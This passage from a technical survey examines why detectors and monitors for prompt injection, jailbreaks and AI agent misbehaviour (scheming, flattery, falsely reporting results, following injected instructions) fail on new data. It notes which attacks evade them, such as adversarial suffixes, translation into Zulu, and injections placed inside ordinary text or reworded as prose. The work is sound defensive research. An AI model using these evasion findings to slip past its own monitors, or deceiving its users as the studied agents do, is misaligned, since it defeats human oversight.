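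A classifier trained to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder features and 89.1% using the raw activations, compared with 5.6% for guessing. On its own, this shows only that the activations contain enough information to identify a dataset. Any useful representation would distinguish email injections from general-knowledge questions, because they differ in subject.

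Fomin ran a better test, removing the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted the dataset and then retraining the probe. The aggregate LODO result fell by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 for random directions, so the removed directions also helped to detect attacks. Results on individual datasets changed much more, with LLMail gaining 21.4 points and InjecAgent losing 34.4. This was one of seven attempted remedies, and none came close to closing the gap.

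| Remedy | Change, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Set shortcut features to zero (on Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Penalise activations that reveal the dataset (adversarial training) | +0.4 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / √(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Weight prompts by 1 / (dataset size) | −1.0 |
| Remove the 16 dataset-predicting directions | −1.75 |

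### How much of the gap is a loss of ranking

The LODO figure of 0.912 pools scores from 17 different detectors. It compares, for instance, a Mosscap attack scored by the detector that never saw Mosscap with an Enron email scored by the detector that never saw Enron. Suppose the attacks in dataset A score 0.9 and 0.8 and its harmless prompts 0.7 and 0.6, while in dataset B the attacks score 0.5 and 0.4 and the harmless prompts 0.3 and 0.2. Each dataset on its own has an AUROC of 1, and one threshold per dataset would split attacks from harmless prompts perfectly. When the datasets are pooled, the attack scores higher in only 12 of the 16 pairs of an attack and a harmless prompt, so the AUROC falls to 0.75. The pooled figure is useful to an operator with one threshold for all traffic, but it mixes poor ranking within a dataset with errors that come from sharing a threshold across datasets.

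Pooling can also create a spurious gap. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) warns that constant differences between the trained models can bias a pooled AUROC, usually downwards. In Fomin's collection, attacks make up 41% of the data without Mosscap, which is all attacks, and 52% without Dolly, which is all harmless questions. A detector that ignored the prompt and output the share of attacks in its training data would therefore score every Mosscap attack below every Dolly question. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) finds this effect in standard classifiers too. In *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), which classifies readers by their eye movements, the pooled AUROC for shuffled labels averaged 0.41 instead of 0.5 in one task, and balancing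 the folds raised it to 0.48 or 0.49. Fomin's probes give attacks and harmless prompts equal total weight in training, which should remove most of this bias but not other differences between the 17 detectors.

The cross-validation figure may be too high for a related reason. A detector that recognises its sources gives higher scores to those with more positives, and *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) shows that this can raise the AUROC over combined datasets above the AUROC within each of them.

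Fomin's figures for single datasets avoid pooling. When each of the six mixed datasets was left out of training, AUROC within that dataset ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of injections in emails, tables and code. The low BIPIA figure shows that the detector ranked those examples poorly. The best threshold also varied between datasets, from 0.01 to 0.73, and using 0.5 lowered F1 on BIPIA by 17 points. Without matching figures from cross-validation, nobody can say how much of the 8.4 points comes from ranking failures and how much from threshold effects.

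An average can also depend on how it weights the datasets. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), accuracy is 90% on a fold of 10 cases and 80% on a fold of 90, so the average is 85% if folds count equally and 81% if cases do. The choice makes little difference for the Llama probe, which averages 80.6% with datasets counted equally and 81.8% with prompts counted equally.

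### Datasets with one label, and labels that disagree

AUROC requires both attacks and harmless examples, so it can't be computed separately for the 11 of 17 datasets that contain only one class. On a dataset of only attacks, accuracy equals the true positive rate (TPR), and a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. The 98.9% accuracy on InjecAgent therefore doesn't show whether the detector would wrongly flag harmless tool replies.

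Fomin repeated the comparison on only the mixed datasets, leaving out BIPIA because it is 95% attacks. Accuracy on the other five fell by an average of 12.5 points, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2. Including BIPIA raises the top of the range to 41.1. This is the strongest evidence that the gap isn't an artefact of single-label datasets. In jayavibhav, for example, half the prompts are attacks, so recognising the source doesn't reveal the label, yet the probe still did much worse when that dataset was left out of training.

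Datasets can differ in what they count as "malicious". In AdvBench, a malicious prompt is one that asks for harmful content, while in Mosscap it is one that asks for a password the system prompt says to keep secret. A detector can learn one definition well and fail a test that uses another. ProtectAI, a detector built for prompt injection, caught 100% of the password-extraction attempts in Fomin's tests and 0% of the harmful requests. This gap probably reflects what ProtectAI was built to detect more than how robust it is.

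The study didn't check this directly, which would have required relabelling the prompts under one definition. Its closest test left out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, but it barely moved for jailbreaks (70.8% to 69.8%) or indirect injections (62.3% to 61.6%). Results also varied widely within a category. With one dataset left out at a time, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. That spread might reflect different definitions of harm within the category, but it can't be explained by differences in definition between categories.

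Two details suggest the gap is, if anything, understated. About 10.5% of the prompts, all harmless, had exact copies in another dataset, which makes testing on the left-out dataset easier. For three of the four language models, Fomin also chose which layer to read by its LODO accuracy, so the test data somewhat influenced the detector.

Liu's experiments on released detectors support the same conclusion, and they don't pool scores from different models. PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA attacks at a 1% false positive rate but 2.1% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. Across 15 detectors, the correlation between their rankings on the two benchmarks was 0.01. PIGuard had trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed InjecAgent's attacks inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had trained on and 55.8% of the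 ones it hadn't. The text around an attack seems to matter more than the words of the attack. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on agent-style inputs, scored highest on both agent benchmarks even though its training data had no detectable overlap with either, so detectors don't always fail on new sources.

Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing won't expose a cue that all the datasets share. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, point out that several lie-detection probes for language models were trained on data in which the system prompt gives away the label, for example by telling the model to be honest or deceptive. If every dataset works like that, a probe can pass LODO by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore put true and false answers under the same system prompt, and many of the eight probes they tested failed.

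### Unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour

A test can also leave out a type of failure. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD, a benchmark for guard models, which are classifiers that read a conversation and flag unsafe behaviour by the chatbot. Released guard models have been trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find anything outside it. The researchers therefore trained their own on 85,164 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, and set the threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations similar to the training data.

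They also tried adding two detectors of unfamiliar inputs. One measures perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text badly. The other measures Mahalanobis distance, how far a conversation's activations lie from those of the safe training conversations, relative to their usual spread. The combined score is the guard model's score plus λ times the unfamiliarity score, with λ as large as possible without lowering recall on familiar unsafe conversations. The table shows recall (TPR) for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B.

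| Test set | Guard model | With both additions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but that average includes the familiar conversations. Over the seven unfamiliar sets alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, and recall on three of the seven stayed close to zero.

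The additions that raise recall also cause false alarms on conversations that are unfamiliar but safe. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but with both additions it flagged 97.8%. With only the Mahalanobis detector added, it flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut that to 7.6% without changing average recall.

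To test whether more varied training data helps a detector catch new kinds of failure, the researchers trained one guard model on six of the seven failures and measured recall on the seventh. They compared it with a group of models, each trained on only one of the six, and counted a conversation as caught by the group if any of its models flagged it. Joint training helped with some new kinds of failure and not with others. With the smallest Gemma model, it gave higher recall than the group on scheming (70.2% against 36.1%) but lower recall on extreme flattery (42.7% against 49.7%).

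### From short inputs to long ones

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). Most of the probes were trained only on short inputs and short conversations. The researchers also tested them on long inputs, in which a request sits before, after or between whole code repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens (word fragments). A probe scores each token and then combines the scores into one, and how well it worked on long inputs depended on how it combined them.

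| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of 20 maxima over tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

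Averaging dilutes a short attack among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the maximum avoids this but makes false alarms more likely on long inputs, as does splitting a document into windows. The five probes are within about five points of each other on short attacks, but the results in that column give no indication of how they perform on long ones.

The researchers set every threshold on short inputs. The attention probe flagged no harmless long inputs but missed most long attacks, which suggests that its scores were lower on long inputs of both classes. If so, a lower threshold for long inputs might catch some of the missed attacks, but error rates at one threshold can't show whether it would.

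Training the attention probe on long inputs fixed its problem with them, but it took 22 times as much compute to train. The windowed probe did nearly as well without training on long inputs, but Kramár and colleagues designed it knowing that long inputs were the problem. Its 3.0% result is therefore weaker evidence of how a detector handles an unexpected shift than the attention probe's 87.9% result.

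### Transfer in one direction

LODO trains on many sources at once. A pairwise test trains on one source and tests on another, then swaps them. Researchers use this design for detectors of machine-written text, and Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, used it for surveillance video with four datasets. Ped1 and Ped2 show walkways, Avenue shows a campus scene, and ShanghaiTech covers several campus scenes. The detector stores image features from normal footage and scores a new frame by its distance from the five most similar stored frames, so an unusual frame, such as one with a bicycle on a walkway, should score high.

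AUROC averaged 0.704 across four image networks when the normal footage and the test footage came from the same dataset, and 0.499, which is chance level, when they came from different datasets. On three of the datasets, the drop was almost the same when a Mahalanobis distance replaced the nearest-frame distance (0.208 against 0.202). DINOv2 had the highest average of the four networks when the datasets matched and the lowest when they differed.

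The direction of transfer mattered as well. A detector built on Ped2 had an AUROC of 0.384 on ShanghaiTech, so normal frames usually scored higher than abnormal ones. A detector built on ShanghaiTech reached 0.589 on Ped2. Over all six pairs, the two directions differed by 0.113 on average. A single similarity score for each pair of datasets could not have predicted this difference, because it would be the same in both directions.

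In all three pairs that include ShanghaiTech, the most varied dataset, detectors built on ShanghaiTech and tested on the other dataset did better than detectors built on the other dataset and tested on ShanghaiTech. This runs against Rashidi's suggestion that a detector built on a busier, more varied scene is more likely to flag the normal frames of a quieter one. Varied footage may cover more of what counts as normal elsewhere. ShanghaiTech's anomalies aren't unusually hard to spot, since detectors built on its own footage averaged 0.695, close to the average for all four datasets. Detectors built on the other three averaged 0.424 on it. These simple detectors look at single frames, and methods trained end to end on video could give different figures.

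## Carrying a fixed threshold to new data

An operator has to choose a threshold before the new data arrive, but the right threshold can differ a lot between sources, as it did between the datasets in *When Benchmarks Lie*. A detector that ranks new prompts well may therefore flag far too many or far too few. A fixed-threshold test measures the size of this error.

### Running the test

The usual procedure has four steps:

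1. Score a set of harmless source inputs that the detector did not train on, and take the 99th percentile of their scores as the threshold.
2. Leave the detector and the threshold unchanged, and score the target data.
3. Count the share of harmless target inputs above the threshold, which is the realised FPR, and the share of attacks above it, which is the TPR.
4. Compute AUROC from the same target scores, to see whether the ranking has changed as well.

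The target labels are used only for counting, so they don't improve the detector. *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) defines the overrun as the realised FPR divided by the intended FPR. If a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless inputs flags 5% of them, the overrun is five.

Small choices in setting the threshold can change the result. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated an earlier study of a probe that detects deceptive answers. The earlier study described averaging the scores of each answer's tokens and setting the threshold to flag 1% of harmless answers. Its released code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores. Correcting this cut the true positive rate on one dataset from 96% to 73.2%, although the probe stayed the same.

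### Two bell curves

A simple model shows what AUROC leaves out. Suppose the scores of harmless inputs follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of attacks follow a curve of the same width with mean d. The difference between a random attack's score and a random harmless score is then also normal, with mean d and standard deviation √2, so:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

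where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.95 requires d to be 2.33. The 99th percentile of the harmless scores is also 2.33, so the threshold for a 1% FPR falls exactly in the middle of the attack scores. The detector ranks 95% of pairs correctly and misses half of the attacks.

The table shows how this detector performs when the scores shift on the target data and the threshold stays at 2.33. The last column gives the TPR after the operator moves the threshold to restore a 1% FPR.

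| Change in the scores | AUROC | FPR | TPR | TPR with a new threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Both classes rise by 1 | 0.95 | 9% | 84% | 50% |
| Both classes fall by 1 | 0.95 | 0.04% | 16% | 50% |
| Only attacks fall, by 1.5 | 0.72 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| Only harmless scores rise, by 1 | 0.83 | 9% | 50% | 16% |

If the scores of attacks and harmless inputs all shift by the same amount, this is a pure threshold failure. Each attack keeps its order relative to each harmless input, so a new threshold restores the original operating point. If only the attack scores fall, this is a ranking failure. The FPR stays on target, so an operator who monitors false alarms wouldn't notice the problem, and lowering the threshold to catch the missed attacks would also flag more harmless inputs. If only the harmless scores rise, both failures occur.

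A TPR can't be interpreted without the FPR. When the scores of both classes rise, the TPR goes from 50% to 84%, but there are also nine times as many false alarms. Lowering the threshold on the source data would have produced the same change, so the higher TPR doesn't mean the detector is better.

### Scores that move while the ranking holds

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, came close to reproducing this example. They kept the prompts, the probe and its 1% threshold fixed, and replaced the language model whose activations the probe reads, as happens when a company updates its chatbot. They tested 18 combinations of model update and dataset.

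The largest increase came from replacing the base version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, with the version trained to follow instructions. The probe's FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12% and its TPR from 39.6% to 79.1%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold on harmless prompts, the TPR dropped to 35.1%, slightly below its original value. Another Mistral update lowered both rates. The TPR fell from 73.8% to 36.5% and the FPR fell to about a twentieth of its former value, while AUROC again barely changed (0.978 to 0.973). Across the 18 combinations, the FPR at least doubled in ten, fell by at least half in one, and changed less than that in the other seven.

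A shift in the average score explains only part of this. For 63 further combinations of update and network layer, Shire and Kim shifted the old scores of harmless prompts to match the new average and counted how many crossed the threshold. This predicted the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of cases. Matching the new spread as well raised that to 90.5%. In the bell-curve example, increasing the spread of harmless scores by half without changing their average would raise the FPR from 1% to 6%.

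The same thing happens when the inputs change instead of the model. Hakim and colleagues trained phishing detectors on public email collections from past decades and set thresholds for a 1% FPR on legitimate mail from those collections. They then tested the detectors on a 2025 collection of emails written by people and by language models. In the table, "embeddings" are lists of numbers that represent an email's content, and the nearest-neighbour detector compares an email's embedding with those of known phishing and legitimate mail. The last column uses a threshold picked on the new mail, which an operator could not do without labels for that mail.

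| Detector | AUROC on new mail | FPR | TPR | TPR at 1% FPR with a new threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word frequencies | 0.977 | 22.9% | 98.2% | 67.8% |
| Embeddings | 0.984 | 20.2% | 99.7% | 65.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.989 | 22.5% | 100.0% | 73.5% |

A hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get roughly 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. A more cautious threshold wouldn't have been enough. Even with the threshold set above the score of every legitimate email in the validation set, the best of the three detectors flagged 8.9% of the new legitimate mail.

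Hakim and colleagues then worked out which class had caused the problem. When the legitimate mail used to set the threshold and to test it came from the same collection, and only the phishing changed from human-written to machine-written, no detector's FPR exceeded 1.2%. When the phishing stayed the same and the legitimate mail came from a different collection, the trained detectors exceeded the 1% target in four of six pairings, and the better detector's FPR reached 58.4%. The threshold and the FPR depend only on the scores of harmless inputs, so a test that collects new attacks but reuses old harmless inputs can't detect this failure.

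The FPR on new data depends as much on the collection used to set the threshold as on the one used for testing. When the legitimate mail in the threshold-setting collection came from a single academic mailing list, the embedding detector's FPR on the 2025 mail was 93.6%; with a broader sample of ordinary mail, it was 10.6%. When thresholds set on the 2025 mail were applied to the older collections, no method's average FPR exceeded 1%. The researchers' own detector scores an email only by its resemblance to known phishing, so legitimate mail can affect the threshold but not the scores. This reduced the FPR in the main test to 5.4%, still more than five times the target, with a TPR of 86.4%. With the threshold set using the mailing list, the detector's FPR was 26.9%.

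The same problem occurs in other fields and with other detectors. *REDE* (2026), a study of cancer tests based on gene activity, found that differences between groups of patients could move the scores of both tumour and healthy samples across a fixed cut-off while leaving AUROC intact. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examines text-similarity guardrails for AI agents. The guardrails' thresholds flagged none of 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On new request templates and document formats, the same thresholds flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other.

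### From curated prompts to real users

For jailbreak detectors, the most thorough fixed-threshold test is the one by Tehabsim and colleagues. They tested four detectors that read the internal state of the language model they guard:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious.
- GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how the model's weights would change in training on the prompt, with those of safe and unsafe examples.
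- HiddenDetect looks for activations associated with refusing a request.
- The linear probe learns its weights from the same 1,600 prompts that MTK uses.

A fifth detector, included as a baseline, flags text if any short stretch of it has high perplexity. Each detector ran on four chat models against twelve families of published jailbreaks.

The researchers set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions that people wrote as training data. They then measured the FPR on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real chatbot users.

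| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Each threshold was set on only 200 prompts, so some deviation from 5% is due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that chance could raise the rate to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates are higher. Small sample size isn't the main cause, because thresholds for MTK set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave a lower FPR than those set on Dolly. The FPR also exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations on WildChat, the second collection of real conversations. Removing prompts with obvious jailbreak wording from WildChat made little difference, so mislabelled attacks probably don't explain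 the high rates.

MTK and the linear probe have a more specific explanation, which is that Dolly also supplied some of the harmless examples that shape their scores. The researchers excluded exact overlaps, but new Dolly prompts still resemble the reference prompts and so get unusually low scores. A threshold set at the top of those scores is too low for prompts from other sources. An operator could avoid this by setting the threshold with harmless prompts from a different source than the reference data.

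The thresholds that exceeded the target FPR also inflated the detection rates. With the Dolly threshold, MTK on Llama-2 caught 96.5% of jailbreaks, averaged across families. With a threshold from ToxicChat, which brought the FPR to 5.4%, the average fell to 57.0%. The linear probe's average on the same model fell from 95.4% to 70.5%.

### A high AUROC with few detections

Even when its threshold is set on the right kind of traffic, a detector can miss nearly all of a family that it ranks well. The table shows results for MTK on Llama-2 across four families, all at the same threshold.

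| Attack family | AUROC | TPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAA (a template and a suffix added to a harmful request) | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| PAIR (another language model refines the request) | 0.936 | 76.8% |
| Zulu (the request translated into Zulu) | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| JailJudge (a mixed collection) | 0.895 | 54.8% |

SAA has a slightly higher AUROC than PAIR but about a seventh of its TPR. This is possible because AUROC is the average share of harmless prompts that an attack outscores. If every attack in a family scored higher than 94.2% of harmless prompts, AUROC would be 0.942. A threshold at the 95th percentile of harmless scores would catch none of these attacks, and one at the 94th percentile would catch all of them. SAA on Llama-2, the family in the earlier example of a threshold failure, comes close to this extreme, which is why a slightly lower threshold catches all of it. Under the equal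 bell curves, an AUROC of 0.942 would give a TPR of about 73% at an FPR of 5.4%. PAIR's TPR is near that figure, while SAA's is far below it.

The suffix seems to hide SAA from the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues built SAA prompts from 850 different harmful requests, and MTK on Llama-2 caught 11.2% of them with the suffix and 93.5% without it. The perplexity baseline caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at a 1% target, presumably because the suffixes are improbable text, but it did poorly on fluent attacks.

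This problem was widespread among the detectors tested. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and language model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a TPR below 20% at the 5% target. Results were worse at a 1% target, where the best average TPR was 41.6%, for the linear probe on Llama-3. MTK on the same model had the highest average AUROC of any combination, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%. Some misses were ordinary ranking failures, though. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.09 on SAA, so it scored the attacks below most harmless prompts.

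Probes for misbehaviour by AI agents show the same steep rise in detection over a narrow range of FPRs. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise agents that report false results to their users, for example by claiming to have deleted emails when they hadn't. Its AUROC was 0.979. There were only 37 deceptive runs, of which the probe caught seven (18.9%) at a 1% FPR, 56.8% at 2% and all of them at 5%. However, the FPR is measured per turn and the TPR per run, and runs averaged 16 turns across the benchmark. If errors were independent, a 1% FPR per turn would falsely flag about 15% of honest 16-turn runs.

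*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports an even wider gap. A monitor used an agent's activations after an injected instruction to predict whether the agent would carry it out. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 test cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. Part of this result may be due to the method for choosing the threshold, which allows for sampling error and is therefore stricter than a plain 95th percentile. Two related monitors with thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate had actual rates of 18.7% and 20.0%.

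Gao attributes failures like these to three causes. There may be too few harmless examples to set a reliable threshold, there may be no threshold that separates the classes at the required FPR, or the data used to set the threshold may differ from the data the detector is later run on. More harmless examples help with the first but not necessarily with the other two. The second can occur even when AUROC is high, so it isn't limited to detectors with poor overall ranking.

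### What happens when the reference data change

A detector such as MTK scores a new prompt by comparing it with reference prompts. At each layer, it finds the harmless reference prompts nearest to the new prompt and counts how many malicious ones are even closer. An anomaly detector then flags prompts whose counts follow an unusual pattern across the layers. Changing the reference prompts therefore changes the scores, and can change them more for some attacks than for others.

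Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by replacing 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts. In the control, the replacements were ordinary harmful requests from the same dataset as the originals. In the other version, they were prompts in the form of SAA attacks, with no overlap with the SAA prompts in the test. The researchers reset the threshold for a 5% FPR after each replacement. Each cell gives the TPR on SAA, then the average TPR on the other eleven families.

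| Language model | Original references | Ordinary replacements | SAA-style replacements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.0% / 55.5% | 70.6% / 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% / 78.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 100% / 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% / 47.2% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% / 56.3% | 0.9% / 55.9% | 100% / 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, adding examples of the missed attack solved the problem completely, but detection of the other families fell six or seven points compared with the control. On Llama-2 there was no such drop. On Mistral, SAA detection fell slightly and detection of everything else dropped from 41.7% to 9.5%. An operator who added examples this way and retested only the family they came from would see a clear success on Vicuna and miss the losses on the others.

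Chance alone can also have a large effect. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the reference prompts at random and kept the test prompts the same, MTK's TPR for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. Average AUROC varied little across random seeds, but the seeds in MTK's released settings ranked first or second out of 50 on that measure for all four models. The researchers draw no conclusion about why the developers chose those seeds, but a score from one such seed is likely to be better than a typical result.

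### Confident misses

The size of a score can matter as well as the side of the threshold it falls on. Some operators send uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model and let low scores through unchecked. For them, an attack that scores just below the threshold does less damage than one that scores near zero.

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, proposes a metric for this called severity. If p is the detector's estimated probability that an input is an attack, and M is the set of attacks that score below the threshold t, then:

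S = the average of (1 − p) over M

The study covers three released prompt-injection detectors, ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions of Prompt-Guard-2. Each detector's threshold is the 99th percentile of its scores on 399 harmless standalone prompts. The five test sets are the source collection, a set of jailbreaks, two sets of documents with injected instructions, and a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to measure it, meaning that the detectors rated the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless.

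That stability follows partly from how severity is defined. A missed attack has p below t, so severity is always above 1 − t. The thresholds were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021, so severity had to be above 0.972 for every detector and above 0.996 for the larger Prompt-Guard. Biswas acknowledges this, and adds that the average score of the missed attacks was between about 0.001 and 0.007, well below most of the thresholds. The misses did score close to zero, but severity would have been close to 1 even if they had scored just below the thresholds. Severity would be more informative for a detector with a threshold near 0.5.

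The paper's proof about calibration doesn't depend on these thresholds. Expected calibration error, which averages the gap between scores and observed attack rates, normally pools attacks and harmless inputs. Suppose a test set of N inputs contains m attacks that a detector misses, giving each a score of at most ε. Their severity is at least 1 − ε. Each can change the pooled error by at most 1/N, so together they add at most m/N. As more harmless inputs are added, m/N approaches zero, while severity stays the same.

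For example, suppose a detector gives a score of 0.001 to every one of a million inputs, 100 of which are attacks. All the scores fall into one bin, where the average score is 0.001 and the actual attack rate is 0.0001. The pooled error is only 0.0009, even though the detector can't tell attacks from harmless inputs and severity is 0.999. The pooled error can therefore approach zero while every miss is confident, provided that the detector also gives harmless inputs low scores.

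Biswas found a milder version of this in the larger Prompt-Guard. On documents with injected scams and misinformation, its pooled error was 0.062. On the attacks alone, the error was 0.907, which means the average attack scored about 0.09. The detector still caught 78.3% of those attacks because its threshold was only 0.004. The attack-only error measures how far scores are from 1, so it is a poor guide to how many attacks get through at a given threshold. It is also not a test of calibration in the usual sense, because even a perfectly calibrated detector gives some attacks low scores unless it separates the classes completely.

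To check whether the missed injections were dangerous, Biswas ran all the injections, caught and missed, against two open language models with no other defence. About 41% worked on one model and 43% on the other. The injections that the two stronger detectors missed worked roughly as often as the ones they caught. In a further experiment, the detectors missed more injections when a language model had reworded them as ordinary prose.

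### Finding the cause by moving the threshold

A low TPR at a frozen threshold can come from a poorly placed threshold or from poor ranking. One way to tell is to set a new threshold on harmless target data, at the same intended FPR, and see whether the TPR recovers. Biswas did this for the three released detectors. In the table, "harmful" documents contain scams or misinformation, and "hijack" documents contain instructions that change what the model does without harmful wording, such as telling it to answer in emoji. The last row is Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary chat model asked to answer yes or no to whether a text contains an injection. Its score is the probability of "yes".

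| Detector | Documents | AUROC | FPR, frozen | TPR, frozen | TPR, new threshold at 1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Harmful | 0.444 | 39.7% | 35.0% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Hijack | 0.424 | 39.7% | 30.7% | 0.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Harmful | 0.894 | 14.5% | 78.3% | 31.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | Hijack | 0.625 | 14.5% | 30.7% | 4.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | Hijack | 0.585 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
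| Chat model as judge | Hijack | 0.909 | 0.1% | 19.5% | not reported |

ProtectAI-v2 is a clear ranking failure. At the frozen threshold, it flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents (FPR) but only about 31% of the documents containing an attack (TPR), so the TPR alone overstated what the detector could do. Holding the FPR to 1% raised the threshold from 0.028 to 1.0, where the detector flags almost nothing.

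A controlled experiment suggests why the ranking failed. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. The added length did not cause the drop, since an instruction scored 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around it but 0.600 with the same amount of meaningless padding. Ordinary text, where such injections occur, seems to hide them from this detector.

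The chat model failed differently. It still ranked 91% of pairs correctly, but it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents when its threshold allowed for 1%, so the threshold was too high for the new data. Biswas calls this a pure calibration failure, which a better threshold would fix, but that probably overstates it. Under the equal bell curves, an AUROC of 0.909 gives a TPR of only about 33% at a 1% FPR. The same calculation roughly matches Prompt-Guard's result on harmful documents, a TPR of 31.7% with an AUROC of 0.894. A new threshold would probably help the chat model, but the model could still miss most hijacks unless the operator accepted more false alarms.

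Biswas tried to predict these failures from how far the target data lie from the source, by training a classifier to tell the source attacks from those in each new test set. The classifier separated them almost perfectly every time, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, even for the jailbreaks, of which the three detectors caught between 86% and 99%. Its scores therefore did not show which attacks the detectors would miss.

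## Recalibrating with a few labelled examples

A detector that does badly on a new source may still have learned most of what it needs. To find out, a developer can label a few examples from that source, use them to correct the detector, and measure how much of the lost performance comes back.

### Splitting the drop into gaps

The test compares four scores on the same metric:

- S (source) is the detector's score on unseen examples from its own sources.
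- F (frozen) is its score on the target data with nothing changed.
- R (recalibrated) is its score on the target data after a correction based on k labelled target examples.
- T (trained) is the score it reaches on the target data after training with ample target labels.

The total drop is the sum of three gaps:

S − F = (S − T) + (T − R) + (R − F)

R − F is the loss recovered with the k labels, and T − R is the further loss that more labels could recover. S − T is the loss that remains even with plenty of labels, for example because the target inputs are harder to classify. It is negative if they are easier. A large T − R is a reason to label more data, but if most of the drop is in S − T, more labels won't help much.

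Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, report most of the scores for one such calculation. They trained all of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to classify texts in the FAID benchmark as written by a person, a machine or both together. After training on student theses and paper abstracts, it correctly classified 93.7% of new texts of those kinds (S) and 72.7% of essays for IELTS, an English-language exam (F). Further training on labelled essays raised its accuracy on essays to 91.5%.

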